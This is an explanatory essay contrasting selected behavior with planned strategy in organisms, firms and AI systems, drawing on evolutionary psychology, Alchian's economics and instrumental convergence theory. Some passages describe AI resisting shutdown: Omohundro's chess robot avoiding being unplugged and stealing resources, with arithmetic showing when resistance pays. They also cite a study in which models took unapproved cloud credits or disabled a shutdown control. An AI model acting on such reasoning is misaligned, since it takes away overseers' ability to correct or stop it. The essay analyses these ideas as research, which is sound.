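# Adaptation-executors and fitness-maximizers: how to tell selected behavior from planned strategy in organisms, firms and AI systems

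## Two ways to arrive at the same behavior

An adaptation-executor is a system that runs behaviors or drives that succeeded under past selection, whether or not they succeed now. A fitness-maximizer is a system that works out what would, in its present situation, best promote the criterion that selection applies to it. The distinction comes from evolutionary psychologists, who hold that organisms carry out adaptations that worked for their ancestors and do not calculate what would leave the most descendants today. It also applies to companies, government agencies, trained AI systems and anything else that a selection process has shaped and that appears to seek resources, survival and influence. Fitness-maximizers are one kind of planner, a system that chooses actions by predicting their consequences for some goal. That goal need not be fitness. For example, someone who saves for thirty years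 to endow a monastery is planning well, even though the plan doesn't give them more descendants.

Large companies are a good first example because their behavior is far more alike than their ownership or products. Nearly all of them try to grow, guard their position against rivals and stay on good terms with the officials who could regulate them. Lobbying records show the last of these. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in Washington in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any Big Tech firm. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the US watchdog group POGO, puts the combined total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia that quarter at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. Issue One's *Armies of lobbyists helped Big Tech rack up victories* (2026) reports that in 2025 Microsoft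 spent $10.1 million and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, spent $8.3 million and employed 42 lobbyists. ByteDance had cut its budget by about a fifth. All of these companies employ lobbyists, even though they spend different amounts and want different things from Washington, including, for some, more oversight.

Lobbying is planned behavior if it exists because someone predicted that it would serve a goal. It is selected behavior if it exists because a selection process kept and spread it, or whatever produces it. Executives at AI companies may have reasoned that lobbying would benefit their firms. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, takes roughly this view in POGO's report, where he says the companies are spending because the public demands regulation. Alternatively, firms that happened to cultivate officials may have survived bad years in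 which others failed, and newcomers may have copied the survivors. OpenAI, a young company whose larger rivals all had Washington offices, hired its first federal lobbyists in November 2023, according to Issue One. It could have done so because it forecast what Congress might do, or because it copied what large companies do. The spending record is consistent with both explanations.

### The route through reasoning

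In the theory of AI risk, the best-known account of why very different agents would behave alike is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as survival, resources and influence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. The standard example, described in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), is a chess robot whose only aim is to win as many games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so the robot acquires the subgoal of not being unplugged. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors,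 so it also acquires the subgoals of getting both, by stealing if that works. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) condenses the self-protection part of the argument.

A little arithmetic shows what carries the argument. Suppose the robot expects to win *N* more games if it stays on. If it does nothing, the chance that someone unplugs it is *p*. If it resists, the chance falls to *q*, and resisting costs it *c* games' worth of effort. Resisting pays when

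(*p* − *q*) × *N* > *c*.

With *N* = 1,000, *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.1 and *c* = 50, the robot gives up 50 wins to gain 400 expected wins. *N* could be a number of paperclips or digits of pi instead of chess wins, so the conclusion carries over to other goals. But *p* and *q* are predictions, and the robot has to have them, compare them and act on the result.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the instrumental convergence thesis and gave it its usual form. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) says that some instrumental values are convergent: many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them because attaining them would raise the chance of realizing an agent's goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. He lists five: preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals intact, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. These values are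 subject to conditions; self-preservation, for example, follows only for an agent whose goal extends some way into the future.

The thesis makes two claims that need different support. The first is that resources and survival are useful for most ends, which is a fact about the world whether or not anyone notices it. The second is that agents will therefore *pursue* resources and survival, which requires something in the agent that turns usefulness into behavior. For Bostrom that something is intelligence, which he defines as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He argues that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize its instrumental reasons. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow likewise restates the thesis as a claim about what instrumental rationality converges on. The thesis is therefore about planners, and Omohundro's "any design" is no exception. In *AGI-08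 Talk*, which accompanied the 2008 paper, Omohundro (2009) allows the system to run on neural networks or theorem provers, but defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal.

Bostrom was uneasy about the word "drive" because it suggests a felt tug, like hunger. Nobody has a drive to file a tax return, though most people with most goals have reason to file one. In the ordinary sense, which is the useful one here, a drive is a built-in pull toward something that was associated with success in the past. Bostrom also saw that such pulls have their own source. An evolved alien, he wrote, would probably have motives related to food, injury and offspring, while an artificial mind need not care about any of those things for their own sake. That contrast was clearer when people could picture an AI as a machine that engineers had given a goal. Today's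 systems are produced by training, which has a good deal in common with selection.

### The route through selection

Useful resources can also shape behavior without anyone recognizing that they are useful. The economist Armen Alchian made this argument about firms long before anyone made it about machines. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) imagines thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has gasoline stations. After a while everyone still moving is on that road, and an observer might call them wise. If the gasoline moves to another road, the pattern of traffic changes too, though no traveler has changed course. Foresight would have put a traveler on the right road, but a traveler could also get there by chance.

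A long run of success does not prove foresight either. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, roughly a hundred pairs would still be playing, through luck alone. To infer anything from the fact that a company has lasted a hundred years, one would need to know how many companies started.

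*The Units of Selection*, by the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), gives three conditions for a process to work like this: individuals must differ (variation), the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce (differential success), and offspring must resemble their parents in this respect (heritability, or more broadly retention). *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary. The mechanism of inheritance can be anything, including culture. Selection also doesn't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use are under selection if one divides faster. The selection criterion is whatever the process in fact rewards.

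If one variant leaves *w*₁ copies per round and another leaves *w*₂, each round multiplies the ratio of their numbers by *w*₁/*w*₂. Unlike the chess robot's inequality, this calculation contains no forecasts, and it works for molecules. Lewontin describes experiments in which an enzyme copied strands of RNA in a test tube, with occasional errors. When the experimenters added a chemical that hinders copying, one mutant strand doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. Starting from equal numbers, and with enough raw material, the mutant would outnumber the original by more than 40,000 to one after an hour at those rates. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

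Lewontin also complained that biologists had widely accepted selection on units other than individual organisms with almost no direct evidence for it. That complaint still applies. It is much harder to show that selection produced a particular habit than to show that some population meets the three conditions.

### Genes, firms and trained models

In genetic evolution, mutation and reshuffling produce variation, the copying of DNA retains it, and success means leaving offspring. The process can be fast. In evening primroses, pollen carrying one version of a certain gene has a 2.7 to 1 advantage over pollen carrying the other. Lewontin calculates that, if nothing opposed it, this advantage would cut the losing version's frequency tenfold in 2.3 generations. This requires no foresight from the pollen, and the same is true of animals when a gene affects their behavior. If animals that eat heavily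 in autumn leave more young, genes for an autumn appetite spread, whether or not the animals have any idea of winter or descendants.

For firms, Alchian likens imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. Profits need only be positive, not the highest possible, because a firm only has to beat its actual competitors. Suppose wages rise and every businessman tells a survey that he has not adjusted his workforce. The firms that happened to use less labor now have lower costs, so more of them survive and the average firm comes to use less labor, as if managers had responded. Managers copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as conventional markups or "proper" advertising policy, and sometimes innovate by copying badly. Alchian offers an argument but no data on which firms survive, and he does not deny that businesspeople plan. Imitation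 also makes selection harder to distinguish from planning, since an executive who decides to copy a rival has done at least some reasoning about what pays.

A language model is a program whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set by training rather than by hand. In the first stage, pretraining, the model goes through a large body of text and, at each point, assigns probabilities to the possible next words (strictly, words and fragments of words). An algorithm then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next word more probable. After trillions of words, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including text in which people scheme, bargain and make plans. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a fault in a program, and a grader gives each attempt a numerical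 score, called the reward. The grader may be a set of automatic tests, a person, or another model. The algorithm then shifts the parameters to make whatever the model did in high-scoring attempts more probable. The reward is a quantity in the formula for changing the model, not something the model receives, and the model may contain no representation of it.

Reinforcement learning fits Lewontin's conditions fairly well. A model's output is partly random, so its attempts at the same task vary. Some attempts earn more reward than others, and training changes the parameters to make attempts like those more likely. For example, a model might occasionally request more computing time than a task requires. If those attempts pass more tests, the next version will request extra time more often, and after enough rounds it may do so on every task, even though no engineer wanted the habit and the model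 never compared the options. Training can equally strengthen the habit of working out what would help, in which case selection has produced a planner. The process differs from biological evolution in some ways. Training usually changes one model, while evolution acts on a population, and the training algorithm computes which way to change the parameters, while mutations occur regardless of whether they help. A second round of selection follows when companies choose which models to release and develop further, and customers choose which to use.

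People do much of this choosing. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on how far natural selection can illuminate advanced AI, points out that AI systems are selected by intelligent agents with foresight, who may prefer docility and obedience, so even a ruthless market might not favor selfish traits. The paper grants that AI systems reproducing on their own, without supervision, would be a grave danger. Selection by people is more like breeding than like natural selection in the wild. But breeders select on what they can observe, and a grader that checks only whether the tests pass will also keep any unobserved habit that helps to pass them.

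### Where the explanations part

Observing a behavior does not reveal its cause. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten AI models office-style computer tasks with a shortcut available, such as taking another team's cloud credits without approval or disabling a shutdown control. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs. The paper calls this "instrumental convergence behaviour", a label it uses for a type of action, whatever the cause.

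In familiar conditions, the cause of a behavior hardly matters for predicting it. If lobbying has been profitable for decades, a firm that lobbies from habit and a firm that recalculates every quarter will both lobby. Their behavior diverges when conditions change, because selection can act only on situations that have occurred. Omohundro argued in the 2008 talk that evolution and markets put pressure only on weaknesses that competitors are exploiting now, while a system that examines itself and thinks ahead will consider every weakness it might have. In Bostrom's darker example, an agent whose only goal is to calculate pi may cooperate with people as long as cooperation yields the most digits, but if destroying them would yield more, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". Alchian's travelers, by contrast, could not adjust when the gasoline moved, and kept to their roads until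 they ran out.

To tell selected behavior from planned strategy, we have to look at how a system responds to new opportunities, how long its old behavior outlasts the conditions that rewarded it, and what it does in surroundings unlike any it has encountered. For example, a government that makes lobbying useless can expect firms that plan to stop soon, but firms that lobby from habit will keep paying for it until losses or replacement end the practice. The problem is harder for AI developers, because a model tested only on tasks like those in its training may give the same results whether it is planning or carrying out behavior selected in training.

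## What evolutionary psychologists mean by adaptation-executors

Human beings are the best-studied example of a selected system living in conditions unlike those that shaped it. They have transformed their surroundings within a few hundred generations, and they can also plan, so either past selection or planning could explain their behavior. In *The Past Explains the Present*, the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides (1990) argued that people are nevertheless "adaptation-executers, not fitness-strivers". Their colleague Symons (1990) made a similar case in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*. Both papers were replies to the anthropologist Paul Turke, who thought human behavior followed fitness more closely. They all meant inclusive fitness, which is success in passing on genes through one's own offspring or those of relatives.

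### Why the past does the explaining

An organism receives its genes at conception, before it encounters its environment, and selection acting today can change only later generations. Tooby and Cosmides therefore explain an organism's design entirely by the past, from one generation ago back to the origin of life.

Another premise is that selection kept whatever machinery led ancestors to reproduce, such as an appetite or a fear, and that this machinery now produces behavior. It need not include a wish for descendants. Tooby and Cosmides call the conditions that shaped an adaptation its "environment of evolutionary adaptedness". This is a statistical composite of the ancestral conditions that mattered to that adaptation, weighted by how common they were and how much they affected fitness, rather than a place such as the African savanna. It differs between adaptations such as the eye and the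 capacity for language.

So if people today behave in a way that promotes their fitness, and not by coincidence, the present must resemble the past in the respects that their evolved mechanisms depend on. Where the present differs, the mechanisms still operate. On Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up together in small groups from infancy, and as adults they had little sexual interest in one another. Tooby and Cosmides explain this by a mechanism that dampens attraction to anyone with whom a person spent early childhood. Among foragers those companions were usually siblings, so the mechanism prevented inbreeding. On the kibbutz it ruled out suitable partners.

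The kibbutz also shows the difference between two ways of doing research. In what Tooby and Cosmides call the correspondence program, a researcher looks for how avoiding childhood companions as mates raises fitness on a kibbutz. The researcher might propose that strangers make better mates because they are easier to deceive, and if the data don't support that, add another constraint and try again. In the adaptationist program, which they favor, the researcher asks what mechanism produces the behavior, what cue triggers it and what that cue predicted for ancestors. Whether the behavior raises fitness today doesn't matter. Symons adds that counting offspring can mislead even about adaptations that still work. Fever may fight infection, yet the people with the highest fevers may have the fewest children because they were the sickest.

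Turke could reply that people think ahead. Following the biologist Richard Alexander, he proposed that consciousness lets people imagine how social situations will play out, and so behave adaptively in situations no ancestor faced. Tooby and Cosmides agree that planning is an adaptation and that it opened new habitats to humans. But a planner has to recognize progress toward its goal, and an act's effect on fitness appears only long afterward. Selection could instead produce drives toward things people can detect, such as sweetness, warmth or sexual pleasure. Economists have modeled when evolution would do this. People then plan how to satisfy those drives, which on this account makes them both planners and adaptation-executors.

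Tooby and Cosmides went further and argued that a general-purpose fitness-maximizer is impossible. Any decision rule needs a cue that predicts how an action will turn out. For example, children who grew up together were usually siblings among foragers but usually unrelated on the kibbutz. Every cue would mislead in some possible environment, so a rule that had to work in all environments could not rely on any cue, and its choices would be random.

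That rules out a perfect maximizer, but an imperfect one could use the cues that work where it lives and replace them when they stop working. Tooby and Cosmides answer that learning also needs a built-in standard of success, and that an organism can't observe its fitness in time to use it as that standard. The second claim seems too strong for humans. Anyone who has read some biology can count children and grandchildren and could resolve to have as many as possible, so we need evidence to tell whether people do.

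### Sugar, contraception and sperm banks

Taste is the usual first example. Sugar and fat were scarce and valuable to foragers, so a liking for them led people to food they needed. Where calories are cheap, the same liking leads people to overeat. Symons considers the taste for sugar an adaptation whether or not it helps anyone now, and thinks fast food may reveal more about human appetite than foragers' cooking does. Technology makes such mismatches common because it lets people manufacture the cue without the benefit, as with saccharin, which is sweet but has no food value.

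A less familiar example from Symons shows how much planning can go into satisfying a misfiring drive. The Efe, foragers in the Ituri Forest of central Africa, had only recently acquired tobacco and cannabis. According to fieldwork that Symons cites, about half the men and a third of the women smoked. Some walked four and a half hours to a village, worked for two hours and walked home with a supply that would last twelve hours. Men who smoked were poorer than those who didn't, and poorer men were less likely to marry. The trips took foresight but were probably bad for fitness.

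Contraception is stronger evidence than sugar, because its users understand what it does. A couple who decide to stop at two children have not misjudged the consequences, as someone who overeats may have. Symons points out that most people in industrial societies know they could have many more children, because they can see similar couples who do, yet few choose to copy them. Tooby and Cosmides cite the Hutterites of North America, a communal farming people who averaged more than ten children per family for years, but hardly anyone asked how to do the same.

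Turke himself suggested that prosperous women might have small families because those who live far from their relatives may feel poor. For most of human history, a large circle of kin made it safe to raise children. Tooby and Cosmides thought this explanation promising. It is effectively an adaptationist hypothesis, because it proposes that a mechanism still responds to an old cue that no longer measures what it used to.

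The argument from sperm banks takes the same reasoning to an extreme. Sperm banks pay their donors, even though a donor can father many children without raising any of them. If men were trying to maximize their fitness, they would compete fiercely to donate and would pay to do it. The example goes back to Symons, who used it in a chapter for *The Adapted Mind*, the 1992 volume that made evolutionary psychology widely known. The 1990 paper doesn't include the example, but its argument about family size uses the same reasoning.

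Applying to a sperm bank is likely to produce fewer children than it first appears, because banks reject most applicants and customers pass over some of the donors who are accepted. The schedule of visits and abstinence is also a nuisance. But a man who cared only about descendants would still apply, and very few men do. Meanwhile, many men pay for erotica, which provides the cues of a mating opportunity but produces no children.

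### The case for behavior that tracks fitness

Human behavioral ecologists study people with methods that zoologists use on other animals, and their evidence comes mostly from small societies without modern contraception. Their working assumption is that people adjust to local conditions flexibly enough to come close to the behavior that would leave the most descendants. Alexander granted that culture does not follow the interests of the genes exactly, but held that it follows them "much more closely than we might have imagined" (quoted in Symons). Few in the field thought that people consciously want to maximize fitness. William Irons, another of its founders, wrote that people strive for intermediate goals such as a good diet or sexual satisfaction, and Tooby and Cosmides quote him with approval.

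Monique Borgerhoff Mulder's work on marriage among the Kipsigis of Kenya is a good example of what this assumption can do. She borrowed a model from zoology, the polygyny threshold, which predicts when a female does better by joining a male who already has a mate. In its simplest form wives share a husband's land equally. A woman then gains by becoming the second wife of a man with *R*₁ acres, instead of the only wife of a man with *R*₂, when

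*R*₁ / 2 > *R*₂.

A married man with 60 acres can offer a second wife 30 acres, more than a bachelor with 20 can. Laland and Brown, in *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis* (2006), report that a model based on this comparison predicted Kipsigis marriages well.

Other studies found fitness benefits in very different customs. Among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, Napoleon Chagnon found that men who had killed had more children than other men of the same age. John and Stamati Crook concluded that polyandry, in which one woman has several husbands, promoted fitness for some Tibetans in the conditions they faced. This breadth is the greatest strength of the behavioral ecologists' case, because a list of fixed habits would not make sense of both second wives in Kenya and polyandry in Tibet, as a single assumption about reproductive success does.

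But flexible behavior can come from a fixed rule. Tooby and Cosmides describe a cleaner fish that typically starts life female and becomes male when it is the largest in its group. The fish responds correctly to a change in its circumstances by following one simple rule. Similarly, a Kipsigis woman who prefers more land will make the same choices as one who estimates how many grandchildren she will have, provided that land feeds children. Symons argues that Yanomamö men who copy successful men and seek whatever their culture admires would also produce Chagnon's correlation, without calculating anything about offspring. These studies show that behavior often matches fitness in societies where the old cues still predict it, as both sides expected, but they can't show what produces the match.

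The adaptationists also have a problem, because nobody can observe the ancestral conditions they rely on, as Turke complained. Tooby and Cosmides answer that adaptations are records of the past, as an eye is evidence that there was light. They admit that inferring the past from adaptations and adaptations from the past sounds circular, but trust that many adaptations taken together will rule out the wrong histories. This is convincing for eyes, but it leaves a lot of room for invention in claims about, say, Stone Age jealousy.

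### How far people lag behind their surroundings

Laland and Brown made a different objection. They say that all organisms lag somewhat because selection takes time, but that evolutionary psychologists have no good reason to think modern humans lag unusually far. They give three arguments for this.

People build surroundings that suit them. A refrigerator does for its owner roughly what a store of acorns does for a squirrel, and clothes and heating keep people in cold countries close to the temperatures human bodies can cope with. Many of the pressures on people in a city may be similar to those on the savanna, even though the two places look nothing alike.

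When a change does cause harm, culture can often repair it without genetic change. Crowded towns exposed their inhabitants to measles, smallpox and typhoid, and for a while the inhabitants were badly adapted to town life. Many towns then acquired drains, clean water and, later, vaccines.

Genetic selection can be quick where culture fails to solve a problem. In West Africa, some Kwa-speaking farmers cleared forest to grow yams. Mosquitoes bred in the water that collected in the clearings, and malaria increased. The sickle-cell gene variant then became more common, because a single copy protects against malaria. Kwa-speakers who farmed differently showed no such increase. Laland and Brown also cite a review of 63 studies of selection in 62 species. If selection of the median strength found in the review kept acting in the same direction, it would shift a trait by one standard deviation, a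 typical amount of variation between individuals, in 25 generations, or about 500 years for humans. Bolhuis, Brown and colleagues (2011), in *Darwin in Mind*, add genetic evidence that selection in the last 50,000 years may have affected as much as 10% of human genes, including many that are active in the brain. They also note that the Pleistocene, when most human evolution took place, was far from stable, so the mind had no single Stone Age environment to adapt to.

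These are good objections to the slogan that modern people carry Stone Age minds, but they weaken the argument that people are adaptation-executors much less. If selection on the brain continued until a thousand years ago, people are executing more recent adaptations, but those adaptations were still shaped by past conditions. The point about culture even supports Tooby and Cosmides. Townspeople built drains because they disliked stench and feared disease, and avoiding disease happens to still promote fitness. People also change their surroundings to satisfy drives that no longer promote fitness. Ice cream and the contraceptive pill make life more comfortable in the sense that Laland and Brown describe, and the pill does so by preventing births. So when people change their environment, they sometimes narrow the gap between their behavior and what would maximize fitness, and sometimes widen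 it. Laland and Brown concede that the taste for salt, fat and sugar is a real case of lag, but regard it as an exception.

Their main evidence that such cases are exceptional is population growth. If modern behavior were mostly maladaptive, they argue, the human population should be falling, but it exploded after people took up farming. Tooby and Cosmides had answered this argument sixteen years earlier. They wrote that the population grew from about five million to five billion in ten thousand years, but that better food production and public health could account for all of that growth while most other behavior contributed nothing or did harm.

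A thousandfold increase in population is also compatible with people falling very far short of maximum reproduction. Over 400 generations of 25 years, it requires each couple to raise an average of about 2.03 children who go on to reproduce. The Hutterites show that couples can have five times that many.

### Counting the descendants

Small families could still increase fitness in the long run. If two well-educated children would have three children each, and five neglected ones would have one each, the smaller family would produce six grandchildren instead of five. Wealthy parents who limit their families might be making this trade-off, knowingly or not. Laland and Brown rely on this kind of uncertainty when they say that, with notable exceptions, the break between adaptive behavior and reproductive success in societies that use contraception is assumed rather than shown.

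Goodman, Koupil and Lawson tested the idea in 2012, using records of about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 and of their descendants over four generations. People who had few children, and people of high social position, had descendants who did better in education and income. The advantage of a small family was greatest among the already well off. But the descendants of small or well-off families did not make up for their smaller numbers by having more children. Having fewer children strongly predicted having fewer later descendants.

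This evidence comes from one country with a generous welfare state, and four generations might not include a famine or an epidemic that would have favored the well-off. Still, it is hard to dismiss as evidence about motives. These parents behaved like people trying to raise successful children, which in twentieth-century Sweden was different from trying to leave many descendants. In earlier societies, where rich families could often keep more children alive, the same parents would have looked like fitness-maximizers.

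### From taste buds to AI

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the idea into discussions of AI with a 2007 blog post, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. The title comes from a sentence in Tooby and Cosmides's 1992 chapter in *The Adapted Mind*. Yudkowsky's contribution was to separate different things that people call "purpose". A screwdriver exists because a designer imagined turning screws. That intention was in the designer's head, not in the screwdriver, which will not change shape to fit a different screw. Similarly, a taste for sugar exists because ancestors who liked sugar had more children. They passed on a sensor wired to a system that makes people want more of what they have just eaten. In a rich country today, the resulting desire for chocolate leads people to plan how to get some, and then, Yudkowsky suggests, to weight gain, fewer dates and fewer children.

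The post makes confident claims with little data. Yudkowsky writes that nobody with the deliberate goal of spreading their genes would eat a cookie unless they were starving. That is surely wrong, since eating one cookie would hardly reduce the number of descendants a person has, and refusing it might offend a potential partner. But people thinking about trained AI systems needed the post's distinction between a maker's goal and the goals of the thing made. The Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, now has an entry on *Adaptation Executors* that quotes the 1992 sentence.

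### The chess program

Many readers have felt that the slogan confuses two levels of explanation by contrasting what organisms do with how they do it. A chess program only executes instructions, but executing them is how it maximizes its chance of winning. Likewise, executing adaptations could be how organisms maximize their fitness, or at least their expected fitness in the environment of their ancestors.

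The objection is right that every maximizer consists of some mechanism, so finding a mechanism can't show that a system isn't maximizing. Symons had used the chess comparison, which came from Turke, to argue that a general rule of "maximize your fitness" would be as useless as a program containing only the rule "win". Such a rule would be useless on its own, but real chess programs contain a test for winning along with much else, and the comparison doesn't rule out an organism built the same way.

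The details of chess programs, however, support the distinction. A traditional program searches several moves ahead, but usually not as far as checkmate. It therefore scores the positions it reaches by proxies that tend to go with winning, such as having more pieces. In that respect it resembles an animal following its appetites. But when checkmate comes within range, the program will give up its queen to get it, because the real criterion is represented in the program and overrides the proxies. People are in an equivalent position when they could clearly have more descendants by forgoing contraception or donating to a sperm bank, but most don't take the opportunity.

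Saying that people maximize expected fitness, rather than actual fitness, doesn't explain why a couple would use contraception. A chess program that is trying to win can lose because it didn't look far enough ahead, but a couple on the pill know that it prevents pregnancy. We can predict much of what they will do from their wishes for sex, comfort and a good start for the children they have. We can't predict it from the claim that they are maximizing fitness by the standards of some ancestral world, because that claim would fit them equally well if they had ten children or none.

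Adaptation-executors and fitness-maximizers differ in what guides their choices. Both execute something, and either may plan. A fitness-maximizer uses the selection criterion when comparing options, so it changes its behavior when it discovers a better way to satisfy that criterion. The same discovery changes an adaptation-executor's behavior only if it also serves one of the system's drives. The distinction is a matter of degree, and people vary. For example, a hereditary ruler who counts heirs is closer to a fitness-maximizer than most of the ruler's subjects are.

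## When selection produces rules, drives or general goals

The slogan that organisms are adaptation-executors and not fitness-maximizers conflates two questions. The first is whether a system pursues the selection criterion or a proxy for it. The second is whether it chooses its actions by following a fixed rule or by planning. Any combination of answers is possible.

| | Fixed rule | Planning |
|---|---|---|
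| Pursues a proxy | A moth that flies toward light | A hunter who plans a trip because he wants meat |
| Pursues the selection criterion | An animal that tries two nesting sites, counts its young from each and keeps to the better one | A ruler who chooses a spouse by estimating how many heirs will survive |

The moth and the hunter are both adaptation-executors, and the ruler is a fitness-maximizer. The nesting animal is an odd case because it responds to the number of its offspring without reasoning, and it is hard to think of a real animal that does this.

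Most people are in the hunter's position, and a company or an AI system could be too. Evidence that a company or an AI system plans ahead doesn't show that it plans for whatever selection rewards.

### Where rules are enough

Fixed rules work well where a single cue reliably indicates what to do. Hair cells on a cockroach's head respond to gusts of air, and a gust makes the cockroach run. Enough of those gusts come from predators to make running worthwhile. The philosopher David Spurrett, in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, takes this example from Kim Sterelny, who calls environments with such reliable cues informationally transparent. A fixed rule does harm when its cue stops indicating what it used to, as happened to moths when people invented candles.

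Rules also become unwieldy as options multiply. The economist Arthur Robson (2001) points out in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* that an animal that may have to choose between any two of *N* foods would need *N*(*N* − 1)/2 inborn rules, one for each pair. With an inborn liking for each food, it would need only *N* likings and some way to compare them. For 100 foods, that is 100 likings instead of 4,950 rules.

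Animals face harder choices than which food to eat. A thirsty animal that sees a water hole and a predator must weigh its thirst against the danger, and the right choice depends on how thirsty it is. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, argues that preferences are worth having when an animal has many needs and many ways to act on them, because preferences put water, food, rest and risk on one scale. Without that scale, the animal would need a separate rule for every combination of needs and risks.

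### Why not want only descendants?

An animal that can compare outcomes might need only one desire, for descendants, and could work out for itself that food and sex are means to that end. *Information, evolution and utility*, by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), presents a model that shows when this would be the best design.

In the model, an agent meets one option, say a chance to eat, and accepts or rejects it. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce. The agent succeeds with probability *p* if it accepts and *q* if it rejects, so the true gain from accepting is *p* − *q*. The agent doesn't know either number. It sees imperfect signs of them, such as a drought or a jealous rival near the food, and forms an estimate of the gain, δ. It values success at 1 and failure at 0. The act of accepting is worth a further *y* to it, which is a built-in liking for the act, or a dislike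 if *y* is negative. The agent therefore accepts when

*y* + δ > 0.

Mutations vary *y*, and the agents whose *y* leads to the most successes take over the population.

Suppose first that the agent's estimates are accurate on average, so that options it expects to raise its chances by 0.1 do raise them by 0.1 on average. The best *y* is then zero, which means that agents that care only about descendants do best. Any liking for food would make the agent accept some meals that lower its chances, and any dislike would make it refuse some that raise them.

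With flawed beliefs, the best *y* is generally not zero. The agent is undecided when δ = −*y*, and selection favors the *y* for which the true gain averages zero at that point. At any other *y*, a slightly stronger or weaker liking would improve the agent's choices.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent underestimates the danger of famine, so that the true gain from eating is on average 0.06 higher than its estimate, δ. If it estimates that a meal would lower its chances by 0.04, an agent with no liking for food refuses, although eating would raise its chances by 0.02 on average. The best liking, *y*, is 0.06, because the agent then accepts whenever δ is above −0.06, which is exactly when eating helps on average.

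Now suppose famines end, so that the agent's estimates become correct. It still likes food, and it now errs exactly when δ lies between −0.06 and 0. It correctly refuses at δ = −0.2 and accepts at δ = 0.1, so the lag shows only in close decisions. If the agent's estimates range evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, it gets 6% of its decisions wrong and loses, on average, less than a fifth of a percentage point of success per decision. Someone who offered it only clearly good and clearly bad meals could not distinguish it from an agent that wanted only descendants.

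Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can change an agent's desires more easily than it can correct its beliefs. A small mutation can make an animal like carrots a little more, while inborn knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would be vastly harder to evolve. No one could learn by trial and error which nutrients lead to healthy births in time to use the knowledge. Their model assumes that the agent interprets all evidence in the same way, whatever the subject. They admit that this is too strict, but real minds do have to use a few general methods for many kinds of decision, and no such method will be right about all of them.

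### How strong a drive should be

The best strength for a liking, *y*, depends on how reliable the agent's own judgment is. Suppose the true gain averages *a* + *b*δ, where δ is the agent's estimate and *b* measures how closely the true gain follows it. The best *y* is then *a*/*b*. In the famine example, *a* was 0.06 and *b* was 1. If *b* falls to 0.1, the best *y* rises to 0.6, and the agent will eat even if it thinks eating would lower its chances by half. If *b* falls to 0.05, the best *y* is 1.2. No estimate can be lower than −1, so the agent always eats, and the drive has become a rule. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that blinking is close to this extreme. People can delay it for only a few seconds, and they have probably never had reliable information that waiting longer was a good idea.

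So people need not feel most strongly about what matters most. Many people fear snakes, even ones they know are harmless, and few fear mushrooms. Samuelson and Swinkels imagine a swamp where one crossing in a thousand ends in a fatal snakebite and the rest are uneventful, and a mushroom that kills two eaters in a thousand and makes the others ill. The mushroom is deadlier per encounter, but anyone who survives it learns to stop. Someone who wrongly thinks the swamp is safe gets no warning, and over a thousand crossings has a 63% chance of dying. A fear that ignores reassurance is more useful where experience can't correct a mistake in time.

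A single activity can also combine planning and a strong drive. A hunter can judge fairly well whether a particular hunt is dangerous, but he can learn little from several good years about whether a famine is coming. On this reasoning, selection should favor a stronger drive to eat meat that is at hand than to hunt for it. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that this is why people find cashews on the coffee table hard to resist but leave the ones in the pantry alone.

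Contraception doesn't fit the famine example. A couple who could raise eight children but stop at two give up a lot of reproductive success, which an agent with a full-strength wish for descendants and a few small likings would not do. Their other likings must be large compared with any wish for descendants. The formula allows this where our ancestors' judgment was poor, and Samuelson and Swinkels infer from the pleasure of sex that people are better at getting sex than at calculating its benefits. But nobody has measured *a* and *b* for our ancestors, so the model is better at explaining why drives exist than at predicting how far they will lead people away from fitness.

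### Inherited and local information

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, reach a similar result by asking who has which information. Some facts, such as the value of fatty food as a source of energy, hold for so many generations that selection can build in a response. Others, such as the position and strength of a hunter's prey, are available only to the individual. Rayo and Robson call the source of the inherited information "Nature" and treat it as an employer who designs the individual's motives, but they make clear that this is a metaphor for trial and error over generations.

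If the individual knew both kinds of fact, a desire for offspring would be enough to produce the best choices. At the other extreme, inborn motives could respond in detail to every local fact, and the individual could be an automaton that takes pleasure only in the correct act for each situation. Rayo and Robson think neither extreme describes people. Nobody is born knowing that a mate with a compatible immune system will have healthier children, and an inborn list of responses covering every hunt would be immense.

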